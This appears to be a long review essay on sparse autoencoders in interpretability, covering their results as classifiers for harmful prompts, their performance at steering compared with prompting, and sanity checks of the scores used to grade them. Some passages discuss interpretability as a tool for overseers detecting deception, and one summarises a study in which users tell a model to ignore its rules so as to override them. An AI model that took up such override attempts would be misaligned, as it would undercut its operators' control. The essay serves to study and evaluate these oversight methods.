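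The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on new kinds of prompts. The best single latent could not fit the training prompts. A probe using about 20 latents classified familiar kinds of prompts almost perfectly but did clearly worse on the new kinds, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

After the first disappointing scores, the team suspected that its SAEs did poorly because they had been trained on general text rather than conversations. It trained new SAEs on conversations and fine-tuned the old ones, in several variations. All the versions did about equally well, and fine-tuning closed about half the gap to the linear probe.

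Another experiment traced part of the remaining gap to the SAE itself, whose reconstruction of the activations had lost information that mattered mostly on unfamiliar prompts. The team trained an ordinary linear probe on this reconstruction, which draws on all the latents at once. Compared with a probe on the original activations, it scored less than 0.003 lower on familiar prompts. On new kinds of prompts, it scored 0.048 lower with the original SAE and 0.039 lower with a fine-tuned one. At a score of about 0.95, a probe ranks a harmless prompt above a harmful one in roughly one pair out of 20, compared with one in a thousand for the probe on the original activations.

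The linear probe benefited from data that SAEs had helped to clean. In an early version of the experiment, one of the best latents seemed to respond to question marks, and Smith and colleagues realised that only the harmless prompts contained questions. They removed this and similar giveaways before the final comparison. They acknowledged that this put SAEs at a slight disadvantage, though they thought they could have found the giveaways without SAEs, given more time.

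### 113 more tasks

A single task might suit SAEs badly, so Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline had made the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. They imitated a practitioner who trains several classifiers, keeps the one that does best on held-back examples, and uses it on new data. They compared the results when the practitioner had five ordinary methods to choose from with the results when SAE probes were added to those five.

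With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then cut the training data to as few as two examples, or varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. Adding SAE probes to the practitioner's options still brought no meaningful improvement on average. The researchers also flipped up to half of the training labels. Mislabeled held-back examples are a poor guide for choosing a probe, so in this test they compared one SAE probe directly with a linear probe. The SAE probe again had no advantage.

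On eight tasks they also changed the test data, and the performance of SAE probes often fell more than that of linear probes. One task was to detect the phrase "living room" in test prompts translated into French. A latent that scored 0.99 in English scored only 0.64 in French, because it responded to the English words but not the French ones. One latent is limited evidence, but it shows that Anthropic's success with translated questions won't always carry over to other cases.

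Kantamneni and colleagues suggested two reasons why their results differed from those of Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic. First, the Anthropic team had used a single topic, which may have been one of the few where SAE probes do better. (Across the 113 tasks, SAE probes beat the baselines 2.2% of the time.) Second, the baseline was weak. The Anthropic team had taken each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, which makes sense if a latent stands for a concept that may come up at any word, but they had then done the same with the raw activations. If the activations are (3, −1) at one word and (−2, 5) at the next, taking the highest value of each coordinate gives (3, 5), which mixes the two words and may not mean anything.

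Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes with baselines on 60 of their tasks. The SAE probes won 19.6% of the time when they could use the whole prompt and the baselines could use only its last token. This fell to 8.7% with a baseline that learns which words to attend to.

Another experiment compared eight SAE designs, published between October 2023 and December 2024, on probing with plenty of balanced data. Newer designs did slightly better, but the improvement was not statistically significant and was much smaller than the differences between individual SAEs. This is a problem for anyone who answers the probing results by promising a better SAE.

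SAEs had one real success. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed a latent that disagreed with many labels in CoLA, a standard collection of sentences marked as grammatical or not, and the latent was often right. By majority vote, three language models judged 25% of the labels to be wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, the latent did considerably better than a linear probe trained on the faulty labels. But on the whole set the two were about equally accurate, and the linear probe could also pick out mislabelled sentences.

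### What went wrong, according to DeepMind

Smith and colleagues gave four possible explanations for their result:

1. Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would have no short list of latents for it.
2. It may be such a combination, but the SAE has learned the simple concepts in a blurred form.
3. The SAE may lack some of the concepts altogether.
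4. The SAE may represent misleading patterns as well as it represents the real ones, so that a small probe has no reason to prefer the real ones.

Better training might fix blurred or missing concepts. But if harmful intent has no short description in terms of simple concepts, the problem is the method itself, at least for this use. The team guessed that several of these problems occurred together, but admitted it could not draw a clear conclusion.

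Kantamneni and colleagues, working with their own tasks, asked another AI model to rank latents by how relevant their descriptions seemed, then dropped the lowest ones. On two tasks with changed test data, this raised the score by 0.024 and 0.052, far less than the SAE probes had lost, so misleading latents were not the main problem there. The "living room" latent fits the idea of a blurred concept better. Its description was accurate for English text but did not indicate that the latent ignored French.

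Critics also cited the DeepMind result. *SAE vs. RepE* quotes Dan Hendrycks, who used it to argue against Anthropic's focus on SAEs. He suggested that a model's operations may not rest on a neat set of human-understandable concepts. The experiment leaves this as only a possibility, because a badly trained SAE would have produced the same scores.

The DeepMind team moved most of its effort away from basic SAE research but did not call SAEs useless. They still expected SAEs to help with exploring puzzling behaviour in models and finding faults in datasets, and said they might return to the basic research if someone made progress on the main defects. They saw the Matryoshka SAE as a hopeful sign. It is meant to reduce feature absorption, in which a latent for a broad concept fails to activate in some cases because a narrower latent has taken them over. But the Matryoshka design was the newest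 of the eight that Kantamneni and colleagues tested, and progress on this defect had not yet led to better probes.

### Was the test unfair?

A commenter on the DeepMind post objected that the experiment was unfair to SAEs in two ways. First, latents contain less information than the activations, and a probe on latents can learn little that a linear probe could not. Second, the team started from a human concept, whereas the appeal of SAEs is that they might find the concepts a model actually uses. For example, the model might have a concept of "schmarmful" intent that matches the human concept 98% of the time. The commenter compared this to a general whose foreign troops have a slightly different idea of honour from his. Understanding their idea would help him predict what they do, even if he would prefer that they shared his.

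The point about information is correct, but it explains only why SAEs should lose on familiar data, not why they lost on new data. Smith and colleagues knew about this disadvantage beforehand and still expected SAEs to win on new data, because discarding information can help a probe if the discarded part is misleading.

The objection about human concepts is stronger, but the linear probe's score weakens it. The probe learned from human labels and then ranked almost every unfamiliar prompt correctly, so something very close to the human concept was easy to read from the activations. If the model also has a schmarmful concept of its own, a company doesn't need it to catch harmful requests. Nanda made a similar argument in the discussion that followed. He would have been content if SAEs had come close to the probe's performance, but a clear gap on a task people care about suggested to him that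 the SAEs had not found the right concepts.

The DeepMind researchers had invested heavily in SAEs, picked a task where they thought SAEs might do well, and retrained the SAEs when the scores were disappointing, so they can't fairly be accused of rigging the test against SAEs. Had SAEs won, proponents would probably not have objected to the human labels, since Bricken and colleagues had taken their own score of 0.96 on a similar task as evidence that SAE classifiers may generalise better.

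Still, researchers can choose a task in good faith and be wrong about what it tests. Smith and colleagues wrote afterwards that they were "a lot more confused" about whether even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on new data. Kantamneni and colleagues conceded that a model's true concepts might give a probe only a mild advantage. So the unfair-test reply fails as a defence of SAEs as classifiers, which is what both groups tested. It protects the claim that latents correspond to the model's own concepts, but only by leaving that claim untested. A better test, which the commenter proposed, is to predict the model's own behaviour, such as whether it will refuse. The DeepMind data can't be used for this because the team labelled prompts as harmful whether or not the model complied.

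### Rough understanding or a complete list

On the social network X, four researchers argued about the DeepMind post: Nanda, his DeepMind colleague Arthur Conmy, Tom McGrath of the interpretability company Goodfire, and Sam Marks, who was by then at Anthropic. Marks copied the exchange into the post's comments.

McGrath was puzzled by the decision to step back from SAEs. He cared about the goal rather than the details of the method, and thought that learning without labels was the only way to discover anything new. Nanda answered that people had originally hoped for much more from SAEs. They wanted SAEs to reveal things nobody was looking for, but also to represent each concept crisply and ideally to break activations down completely. He said the team had tested the hopes for crispness and completeness, and that the hope of finding something unexpected remained.

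Marks argued that the experiments had not tested even that. Even if an SAE broke activations down perfectly into concepts people understand, he said, a probe on a few of its latents might generalise no better than an ordinary probe. He thought the experiments had tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, so a negative answer would count against interpretability in general rather than SAEs in particular.

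This defence is unusual because it defends SAEs by extending the criticism to the whole field. Marks accepted this. He wrote that when a simple method that uses no interpretability beats an SAE, researchers should conclude that interpretability is less necessary than they had thought. He counted a linear probe as such a method if people use it only to classify. Conmy mostly agreed, and said that he had lowered his expectations of interpretability and changed what he worked on.

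Nanda replied that probing was only one of his reasons. Other groups had reported failures with steering and with removing knowledge from models, SAEs had many defects, and the few successes looked contrived or involved discovery. He argued that if SAEs were as good as people had hoped, it should not be this hard to find uses for them. Marks's objection doesn't defeat that argument, which doesn't depend on any single experiment being a perfect test.

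In a later comment, Marks said he now saw how much the disagreement depended on what people had hoped for. Many researchers, "maybe most", had seen SAEs as a step towards "enumerative safety", the hope of listing every feature in a model accurately enough that an overseer could check the list for dangerous ones. Marks thought their disappointment reasonable, but he had long doubted that complete and exact interpretability was worth much more than a rough version. If interpretability was ever going to be useful, he wrote, "shitty, vague interpretability should already be useful".

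Marks, at least, held the modest view before the negative results arrived, as his earlier statements show. He listed them himself, evidently expecting readers to suspect that he was narrowing the claim after the failure. In one, he proposed using a vague understanding of a model to guess which of its parts respond to a misleading cue. In a message to Nanda, after publishing a paper on SAEs in 2024, he described looking for applications that need only a little insight into a model. And in April 2024 he said a core thesis of his research was that a poor understanding might already be enough for safety applications. The private message is weak evidence for outsiders, although Nanda could have contradicted it.

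Marks's record doesn't show that the field had always aimed for rough understanding. Marks named nobody who believed in enumerative safety, but the early hopes Nanda described come close to it. Smith and colleagues also wrote that the field's large investment in SAEs made most sense if SAEs could transform interpretability. A proponent who shared those hopes in 2023 can't cite Marks's record as evidence that rough understanding was always the aim.

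### Nurses and professors

Marks had an example to support the modest view. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), by Marks, Rager and colleagues, introduced SHIFT, a procedure in which people use their understanding of individual latents to repair a classifier. Marks considered this a fair test of interpretability, unlike a probe that picks latents by statistics alone. *EIS XIII*, a 2024 post that criticised Anthropic for not showing that its SAEs beat baselines in practice, still credited the work as a proof of concept on a practical task.

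The task was to tell nurses from professors using short biographies. In the training data, gender predicted profession perfectly, so a classifier could succeed by using gender alone. On test data without that link, an ordinary probe was only 63% accurate, compared with 93% for a probe trained on unbiased data. To apply SHIFT, a person inspects the latents that most affect the classifier and switches off those unrelated to profession. Switching off 55 latents raised accuracy to 88.5%, and some further training on the biased data raised it to 93%. Marks was impressed that this required no labelled data that separated gender from profession.

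*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* describes a much simpler way to get the same result, which is to delete "she", "he", "Mr", "Mrs" and similar words from the biographies and then train an ordinary probe on the remaining text. This gave 93.7% accuracy without an SAE. With a different model, a probe that used only the average of the input word embeddings reached 92.7%.

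SHIFT itself may have been doing something similar. Of the 55 latents, ten came from the very start of the model, where the activations still represent single words. Switching off only those ten gave an accuracy of 85.6%, slightly more than the 84% from switching off the other 45.

The comparison is a little less one-sided than the headline figures suggest. Deleting words gave 93.7% at an early layer of the model, but 86.5% at the layer Marks and colleagues had used, which is below SHIFT's result there. Someone with only biased data might not have known which layer to pick. But deleting a few words takes almost no work, while SHIFT needs a set of trained SAEs and a person to read the latents.

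Marks had already mentioned the word-deletion result in the exchange on X. He admitted that the task was easier than he had thought and that he was now less confident that SHIFT would work on harder ones. He stood by the conceptual argument that interpretability could remove a misleading cue where almost no other technique had a chance. His main hope was for cases where researchers can't collect data that separate two kinds of reasoning. For instance, a model that reports what it believes and a model that reports what its user believes may give identical answers throughout training. One reader doubted that such cases would be common in practice if researchers put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

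Marks's reply makes a prediction that could fail here, because deleting words can't separate those two models. The post about word deletion recommends tests of this kind, such as using SHIFT to build a better deception detector. It also mentions promising results for similar methods on more complex datasets, but all of them were in fairly artificial settings and none separated concepts relevant to safety.

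## Sparse autoencoders against prompting for steering models

Neel Nanda doubted SAEs partly because other groups had failed to steer models with them. Steering is harder than probing because it has to change what the model writes without damaging the rest of its behaviour.

To steer with an SAE, a researcher searches the latents' descriptions for the concept they want. Each latent has a direction, which is the list of numbers it contributes when the SAE rebuilds the activations. The researcher multiplies that direction by a chosen strength and adds the result to the activations while the model runs. If the activations at some word are (1, 4, 2), the direction is (0, 0.6, 0.8) and the strength is 10, the model continues from (1, 10, 10). In a variant called clamping, the researcher instead fixes the latent at a chosen value, regardless of the text.

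### What the Golden Gate demonstration promised

For 24 hours in 2024, anyone could talk to a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with its Golden Gate Bridge latent turned up. When a user asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* distinguishes turning up a latent from fine-tuning and prompting, and calls it "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations. Anthropic hoped to adjust latents for deception or dangerous code in the same way, but did not claim that steering worked better than prompting.

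Anthropic's own tests soon cast doubt on the word "precise". *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024) reported tests of 29 latents related to social bias and politics. Moderate steering left the model's general knowledge mostly intact, and two latents related to neutrality reduced nine kinds of bias. But a latent that responded to discussions of gender bias also raised the model's age bias score by 13%. A latent for anti-abortion views raised anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, compared with 3.9% for a latent about immigration itself. Anthropic explained that it had chosen latents by the texts that activate them, which doesn't guarantee a matching effect on the output. In a small preliminary comparison, prompting was about as well targeted as steering.

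### AxBench

Three months later, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods on a much larger scale. It used two layers each of two Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The 500 concepts for each layer came from the published descriptions of SAE latents, so each had a latent that supposedly represented it.

The steered model answered ordinary instructions unrelated to the concept. An AI judge gave each answer three marks of 0, 1 or 2, for how well it included the concept, its relevance to the instruction and its fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which a low mark reduces more than it would an ordinary average. Marks of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and any zero makes the overall score zero, so a model that only repeats "bridge" scores zero. For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths on five instructions and scored the best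 one on five others.

Prompting, in which another AI model wrote an instruction to include the concept, averaged 0.894. Two fine-tuning methods that train a small number of extra weights, LoReFT and LoRA, averaged 0.741 and 0.615. SAEs averaged 0.165, lower than even the difference vector (0.239), which is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. SAEs scored higher than several other methods, including steering along the direction of a linear probe (0.098). SAEs also did badly at detecting concepts, in line with the probing studies.

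Wu and colleagues had a stake in the outcome because their paper also introduced their own method, ReFT-r1, which learns one direction per concept from labelled examples. It averaged 0.543. But they hadn't invented prompting or difference vectors, and they thanked Nanda for advice on choosing latents. They attributed the poor SAE scores partly to the latents' descriptions, which tended to be shallow. To allow for this, they used labelled examples to find the latent that best detected each concept, but steering with those latents scored slightly lower, at 0.157.

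### Were these the wrong latents?

That last result counts against blaming the descriptions alone, but it fits the reply in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, May 2025). The paper argues that the latents that respond to a concept in the input are usually different from those that make the model produce it.

They first project each latent's direction onto the model's vocabulary, which gives the 20 words or word fragments that the latent should promote most. A latent's input score is the share of the words activating it most strongly that are on this list. To get the output score, they give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", turn the latent up very high, and look at the highest-ranked word from the list:

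output score = (1 − r/V) × p, minus the same quantity without steering

where p is the word's probability of coming next, r is its rank among all possible words and V is the size of the vocabulary. If the latent makes "hair" the most likely next word with a probability of 0.8, the score is about 0.8. This takes a single run of the model per latent and no labelled examples.

One latent in an early layer responded to the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Moderate steering with it had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if continuing the phrase "primary school". A latent in a later layer had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced text about a girl in a crowd, "her hair a mess". In both Gemma models, latents in early layers mostly had high input scores, those in late layers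 had high output scores, and few scored high on both.

The selection rule is to discard latents with low output scores. Arad and colleagues first showed that this made the model use more of the listed words, whereas discarding latents at random did not. This test is slightly circular, because the output score is based on the same lists. AxBench was a more independent test, and they ran it on Gemma-2-9B:

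| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference vector | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun by Arad and colleagues without the filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, with output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, which is correct relative to the published SAE score. But their own rerun without the filter scored higher than that, perhaps because they sampled different instructions and used a different AI judge. Compared with the rerun, the filter raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and by 21% at layer 31. The scores for the other methods come from the original paper, so a judge that gives higher scores would have raised only the SAE results.

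Even on the published numbers, the filtered SAEs scored below prompting, LoReFT and LoRA at both layers, and below ReFT-r1 at layer 20. The filter removes concepts along with their latents, so the SAE average covers only the remaining concepts, while the averages for the other methods cover all 500. Someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept may find that the filter has removed it.

### Better labels

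In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) offered what they called a partial rebuttal of AxBench. They relabelled the latents using posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They measured how well each latent's activity predicted each tag and kept the 50 best matches. On several forums, steering Gemma-2-9B with these latents scored about as well as AxBench had reported for LoRA. Randomly chosen latents with their official descriptions did about as badly as AxBench had reported.

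This supports the general complaint that AxBench tested badly chosen latents, but it weakens the specific diagnosis by Arad and colleagues. Jørgensen and Hansen included the output score in their procedure, but it improved their results only modestly. Latents chosen only because they responded to a topic could often make the model produce it too.

Labelled examples did not help in AxBench, probably because Wu and colleagues started from a fixed list of concepts and had to find a latent for each, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the topics that had a good latent. Prompting also scored higher on Jørgensen and Hansen's simpler topics and stayed ahead overall. They concluded that SAE steering is "*controlled* damage" to a model, more useful for checking what a latent represents than in a product.

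### Is prompting an unfair rival?

Jørgensen and Hansen also remark that the comparison with prompting can seem unfair, because developers train these models to follow instructions. Peng and colleagues explain prompting's success the same way. The explanation is surely right, but it's a weak defence of SAEs as a way to control a model, because people who want a model to mention baseball can rely on that training and just ask. It also doesn't explain why SAEs lost to difference vectors, which don't involve instructions either.

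If instruction training made prompting unbeatable, no method that edits activations should win. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, found one that does. They noticed that a prompt changes the activations strongly at some words and hardly at all at others, whereas most steering methods push equally hard everywhere. So they trained small modules to imitate the changes a prompt makes, with a separate strength for each word. Applied at every layer, this scored 1.120 on AxBench's layer-20 concepts for Gemma-2-9B, against 1.075 for prompting, and 0.871 against 0.731 on the 2B model. (On the smaller model the answers became noticeably less relevant to the instruction.)

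Their simpler variants are more damaging to SAEs. One adds a single fixed vector at a single layer, with the same strength at every word, as AxBench did with SAE latents. It scored 0.903 on the 9B model. So many of these concepts did have a direction that steers well, and training on 72 examples per concept was enough to find it. Either the SAE had missed that direction, or its description would not have led anyone to it.

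### Where prompts fail

A better argument for steering is that it might still work when prompts fail, for example when a user tells the model to ignore its instructions. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), a team that included AxBench's two lead authors, tested this in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*. They trained steering vectors on pairs of answers with and without a concept, then applied the vectors in reverse to suppress the concept. Under normal conditions, prompting the model to avoid the concept worked better.

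They then chose 20 simple rules and had users try to override them. On the largest model, Gemma-3-27B, the steering vector scored 0.734, while the prompt scored 0.275 when it came before the user's message and 0.135 when it came after. The prompts did worse on larger models, which are better at following instructions, including instructions to break the rules. On Gemma-2-9B, a vector at layer 20 easily beat the prompt, but one at layer 31 scored 0.518, below the prompt's 0.561. When users instead filled the context with examples of rule-breaking, the vector did about as well as a prompt placed after the user's message.

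So steering can help where prompts fail, but that experiment used trained vectors, not SAE latents. The closest SAE evidence is in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, by O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues. They used a single prompt to find latents for refusal. Amplifying these latents made the model refuse many more unsafe requests, including ones designed to get past its safeguards. It also lowered the model's scores on factual recall and reasoning, and stronger steering lowered them further.

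### Steering with many latents

AxBench and its first critics steered with one latent at a time. Later work mostly combines many latents, though the evidence that this helps is mixed. *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, which tried to recreate the Golden Gate demonstration with an open model, found that several Eiffel Tower latents worked only marginally better than one well-chosen latent. It also found that clamping worked better than adding, contrary to AxBench's results on Gemma, and that only a narrow range of steering strengths was usable.

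Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, had more success with large sets of latents, chosen using examples of wanted and unwanted output. The best SAE method made Llama-2-7B's output less toxic in 85.3% of cases, compared with 67.9% for a difference vector. On Gemma-2-2B it was 75.5% against 70.8%, and on a task about conflicting knowledge the two methods tied at about 60%. The toxicity results reverse AxBench's ranking of SAEs and difference vectors, but Liu and colleagues did not compare either method with prompting. They also found that replacing half of the top 100 latents with randomly chosen lower-ranked ones sometimes improved the results, so the usual selection rules still miss good latents.

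*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Morise, November 2026) reported that steering Gemma-2-9B with 100 SAE latents beat a prompt instruction at making the model ask a particular kind of question about a topic, such as one about causes or alternatives. Steering won for five of the seven kinds tested. However, Morise reported the best steering result over a range of strengths, an adjustment the prompt didn't have, and built each steering vector from at least 10,000 labelled example questions. Using that much labelled data removes the SAE's main attraction, which was that it didn't need labels.

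### How much of the claim survives

Arad and colleagues answered AxBench with a testable explanation. They accepted its metric, identified the cause as a gap between what activates a latent and what the latent does, and predicted that removing latents with low output scores would help while removing random ones would not. Anthropic had described this gap before AxBench existed, so they didn't invent it to save the method. Researchers now treat the gap as established, and *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026), for instance, mentions it as background. It is less certain how much of AxBench's result the gap explains, because the effect that Jørgensen and Hansen measured was modest.

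Later evidence supports the claim that some latents steer a model about as well as a light fine-tune, once someone has tested them or relabelled them with human data. This is more limited than what the Golden Gate demonstration seemed to show in 2024, which was that a researcher could read a latent's description, turn the latent up and get that concept. For most purposes, a prompt is still easier and works better.

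The distinction between input and output also complicates using SAEs for safety. If few latents both respond to a concept in the input and steer the output toward it, an overseer who has found a latent that reliably responds to deception can't assume that turning it down will make the model more honest. Arad and colleagues tested only turning latents up, so even the latents that passed their filter would need a separate test of the effect of turning them down.

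## Whether sparse autoencoder scores beat random baselines

SAEs lost to linear probes and to prompts, but a defender can still argue that their latents match the concepts a model really uses, and that classifying and steering are poor ways to show it. The evidence for that argument has mostly been a handful of scores that researchers use to grade SAEs. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, February 2026) reported that SAEs with important parts left at or near random values score almost as well as fully trained ones.

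### How researchers grade an SAE

The part of an SAE that turns activations into a strength for each latent is the encoder, and the part that stores the latents' directions and rebuilds the activations from them is the decoder. The standard training procedure makes this loss as small as possible, averaged over many inputs:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

x is the original list of activations, x̂ is the rebuilt list and z holds the strengths of the latents. The first term is the squared error. The second is the sum of the strengths multiplied by λ, a number the researcher chooses. This second term pushes most latents to zero. Some newer designs limit the number of active latents directly. TopK keeps only the k strongest for each input, while BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some inputs can use more latents than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent.

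The loss does not measure whether latents match concepts. Researchers hope that latents which can rebuild the activations using only a few at a time will be the model's concepts, but Smith and colleagues point out that nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check them against. Researchers therefore rely on indirect scores, and Korznikov and colleagues examined four of them.

Explained variance measures how well the SAE rebuilds the activations:

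explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

where x̄ is the average list of activations. If always guessing the average gives a squared error of 100 and the SAE's error is 15, the explained variance is 0.85.

Automated interpretability measures how well a short description predicts when a latent is active. In the version Korznikov and colleagues used, GPT-4o-mini writes the description from up to 15 texts. A second copy gets only the description and 100 new texts, half of which activate the latent, and guesses which ones do. The score is the share of correct guesses, so random guessing averages 0.5.

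Sparse probing picks the latent that best separates examples of a concept from other texts and measures that latent's accuracy as a classifier. Causal editing replaces some latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit changes the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan but leaves its answer for the language Parisians speak as French. The score averages success at changing the country and preserving the language.

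SAE researchers doubted such scores long before 2026. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that a model with one of the best SAEs inserted into a single layer usually predicted text no better than a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power. Neel Nanda replied, "I think we just don't know how to evaluate SAE quality." Smith and colleagues later warned that an average score over randomly chosen latents can hide a few that are always active and make no sense, because they barely lower the average.

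### A repair for feature absorption

Feature absorption happens because it lowers the training loss. Suppose a model represents a comma as a "punctuation" direction plus a "comma" direction, at right angles and each with strength 1. An SAE with a separate latent for each direction incurs a penalty of 2λ. It could instead give the comma latent the combined direction. If every latent's direction has length 1, that single latent needs a strength of √2, and the penalty falls to about 1.41λ with no loss of accuracy. The punctuation latent is then inactive on commas, and anyone using it to find punctuation will miss them.

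Matryoshka SAEs change the loss to discourage this. A small group of latents has to reconstruct the activations on its own, then a larger group that contains it, and so on up to the full set. A punctuation latent in the smallest group therefore still has to activate on commas, even if a larger group adds a latent for commas. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which Nanda co-wrote, tested this on artificial data in which specific features always appeared together with a general one. In the ordinary SAE, the general latent didn't activate when a specific feature was present. The Matryoshka SAE avoided this problem.

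*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that Matryoshka SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B had much less feature absorption than other designs and reconstructed the activations about as well. They also ranked first or near first among SAEs on sparse probing and on removing a chosen concept. But they take more compute to train, and two training runs are not guaranteed to find the same features.

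This is a respectable way to promise a better version of a method. The designers named a cause, changed the loss to remove it, and made a prediction that could have failed. But they only improved how one SAE compares with other SAEs.

### SAEs trained on models that have learned nothing

A model with random weights has learned no concepts, so a score that detects learned concepts should drop sharply for an SAE trained on one. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. In many settings, the interpretability scores and the accuracy of the reconstructed activations were similar for random and trained models. In a control that replaced each occurrence of a word with new random noise, the interpretability scores fell to about chance.

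The structure may come from the text itself. When a random network receives a rare word like "serendipitous", it still passes on some trace of which word it was. An SAE can pick up that trace, and a latent for a single word is very easy to describe. Heap and colleagues found that the number of different words that activate a latent did separate trained models from random ones. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while in random models they stayed tied to one or a few.

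Two earlier studies had reported results more favorable to SAEs. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) found that interpretability scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one, and a 2024 study of chess-playing models by Karvonen and others found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. Heap and colleagues also saw a gap in their smallest models, but it narrowed as the models grew. Chess models may also differ from language models because a useful concept such as a fork isn't necessarily rare on the board the way an unusual word is in text.

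Korznikov and colleagues cite Heap and colleagues' paper under an earlier title, "Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers". The current title makes a narrower and better supported claim, that the metrics are at fault. Heap and colleagues concede that a sparse autoencoder trained on a random model may be faithfully describing the simple things that model does.

### Recovering planted features

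Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data whose true features they knew. They used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the features and made each data point by adding about 20 of them with varying strengths. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

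When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features. BatchTopK found 3. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, so the task was possible.

In a more realistic version of the experiment, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features while the other three recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. These percentages understate how useful the SAEs would be to someone interested in typical inputs, because the most common 7–9% of features account for 50–59% of all feature activations in the experiment. But an overseer looking for signs of deception may be looking for something rare, and for rare features the low percentage is the relevant one.

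These data may not resemble real models. The planted features occurred independently of one another, whereas features of real text can be related, as when every comma is also punctuation. Korznikov and colleagues reply that if SAEs fail in the simple case, a realistic one would only be harder. That doesn't follow for Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to exploit relations between general and specific features that these data lacked. However, a second test supports Korznikov and colleagues. On SynthSAEBench, an artificial benchmark with correlated features, Matryoshka SAEs had the lowest recovery of the four designs and TopK again had the highest.

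Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit leaves less room for wrong solutions. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general reason to expect such differences by showing that each design assumes a particular arrangement of concepts. TopK assumes that concepts differ in angle and all take up the same number of dimensions. This describes the planted features well, since each is a single direction, but it doesn't always describe real models. Some represent the days of the week as a circle, for example, which needs two dimensions.

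### SAEs with random parts

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and compared them with three kinds of partly random SAE. One had a random decoder that never changed. Another had a decoder that could move, but only within a cosine of 0.8 of its random start. The last had a random encoder and learned only its thresholds and its decoder. These are the results for BatchTopK with an average of 160 active latents:

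| Version of the SAE | Explained variance | Probing, best latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder within 0.80 of random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Decoder within 0.90 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| Decoder within 0.95 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| Random decoder | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| Random decoder, matched to real activations | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
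| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The matched decoder used random directions with the same overall spread as real activations, so it contained some information about the model.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) with a random decoder was nearly as good as a trained one at probing but much worse at reconstructing activations and at editing. An SAE whose decoder could move slightly from its random starting values matched the trained SAE at editing, did somewhat worse at probing, and scored 0.88 on interpretability, against 0.90 for the trained SAE. The SAE with a random encoder scored lowest on interpretability, with only about 30% of its latents above 0.7.

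Korznikov and colleagues summarise their results by saying that their baselines "match" trained SAEs, with 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. The 0.69 and 0.73 come from different baselines, and the one that scored 0.69 on probing scored only 0.55 on editing.

Their own significance tests also don't fit the word well. They repeated the comparison on two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, with three training runs each. Trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing, and 20 of 30 for editing. Some of those comparisons involve weaker random starts that the main results leave out. With only three runs per version, a difference that isn't significant may still be real.

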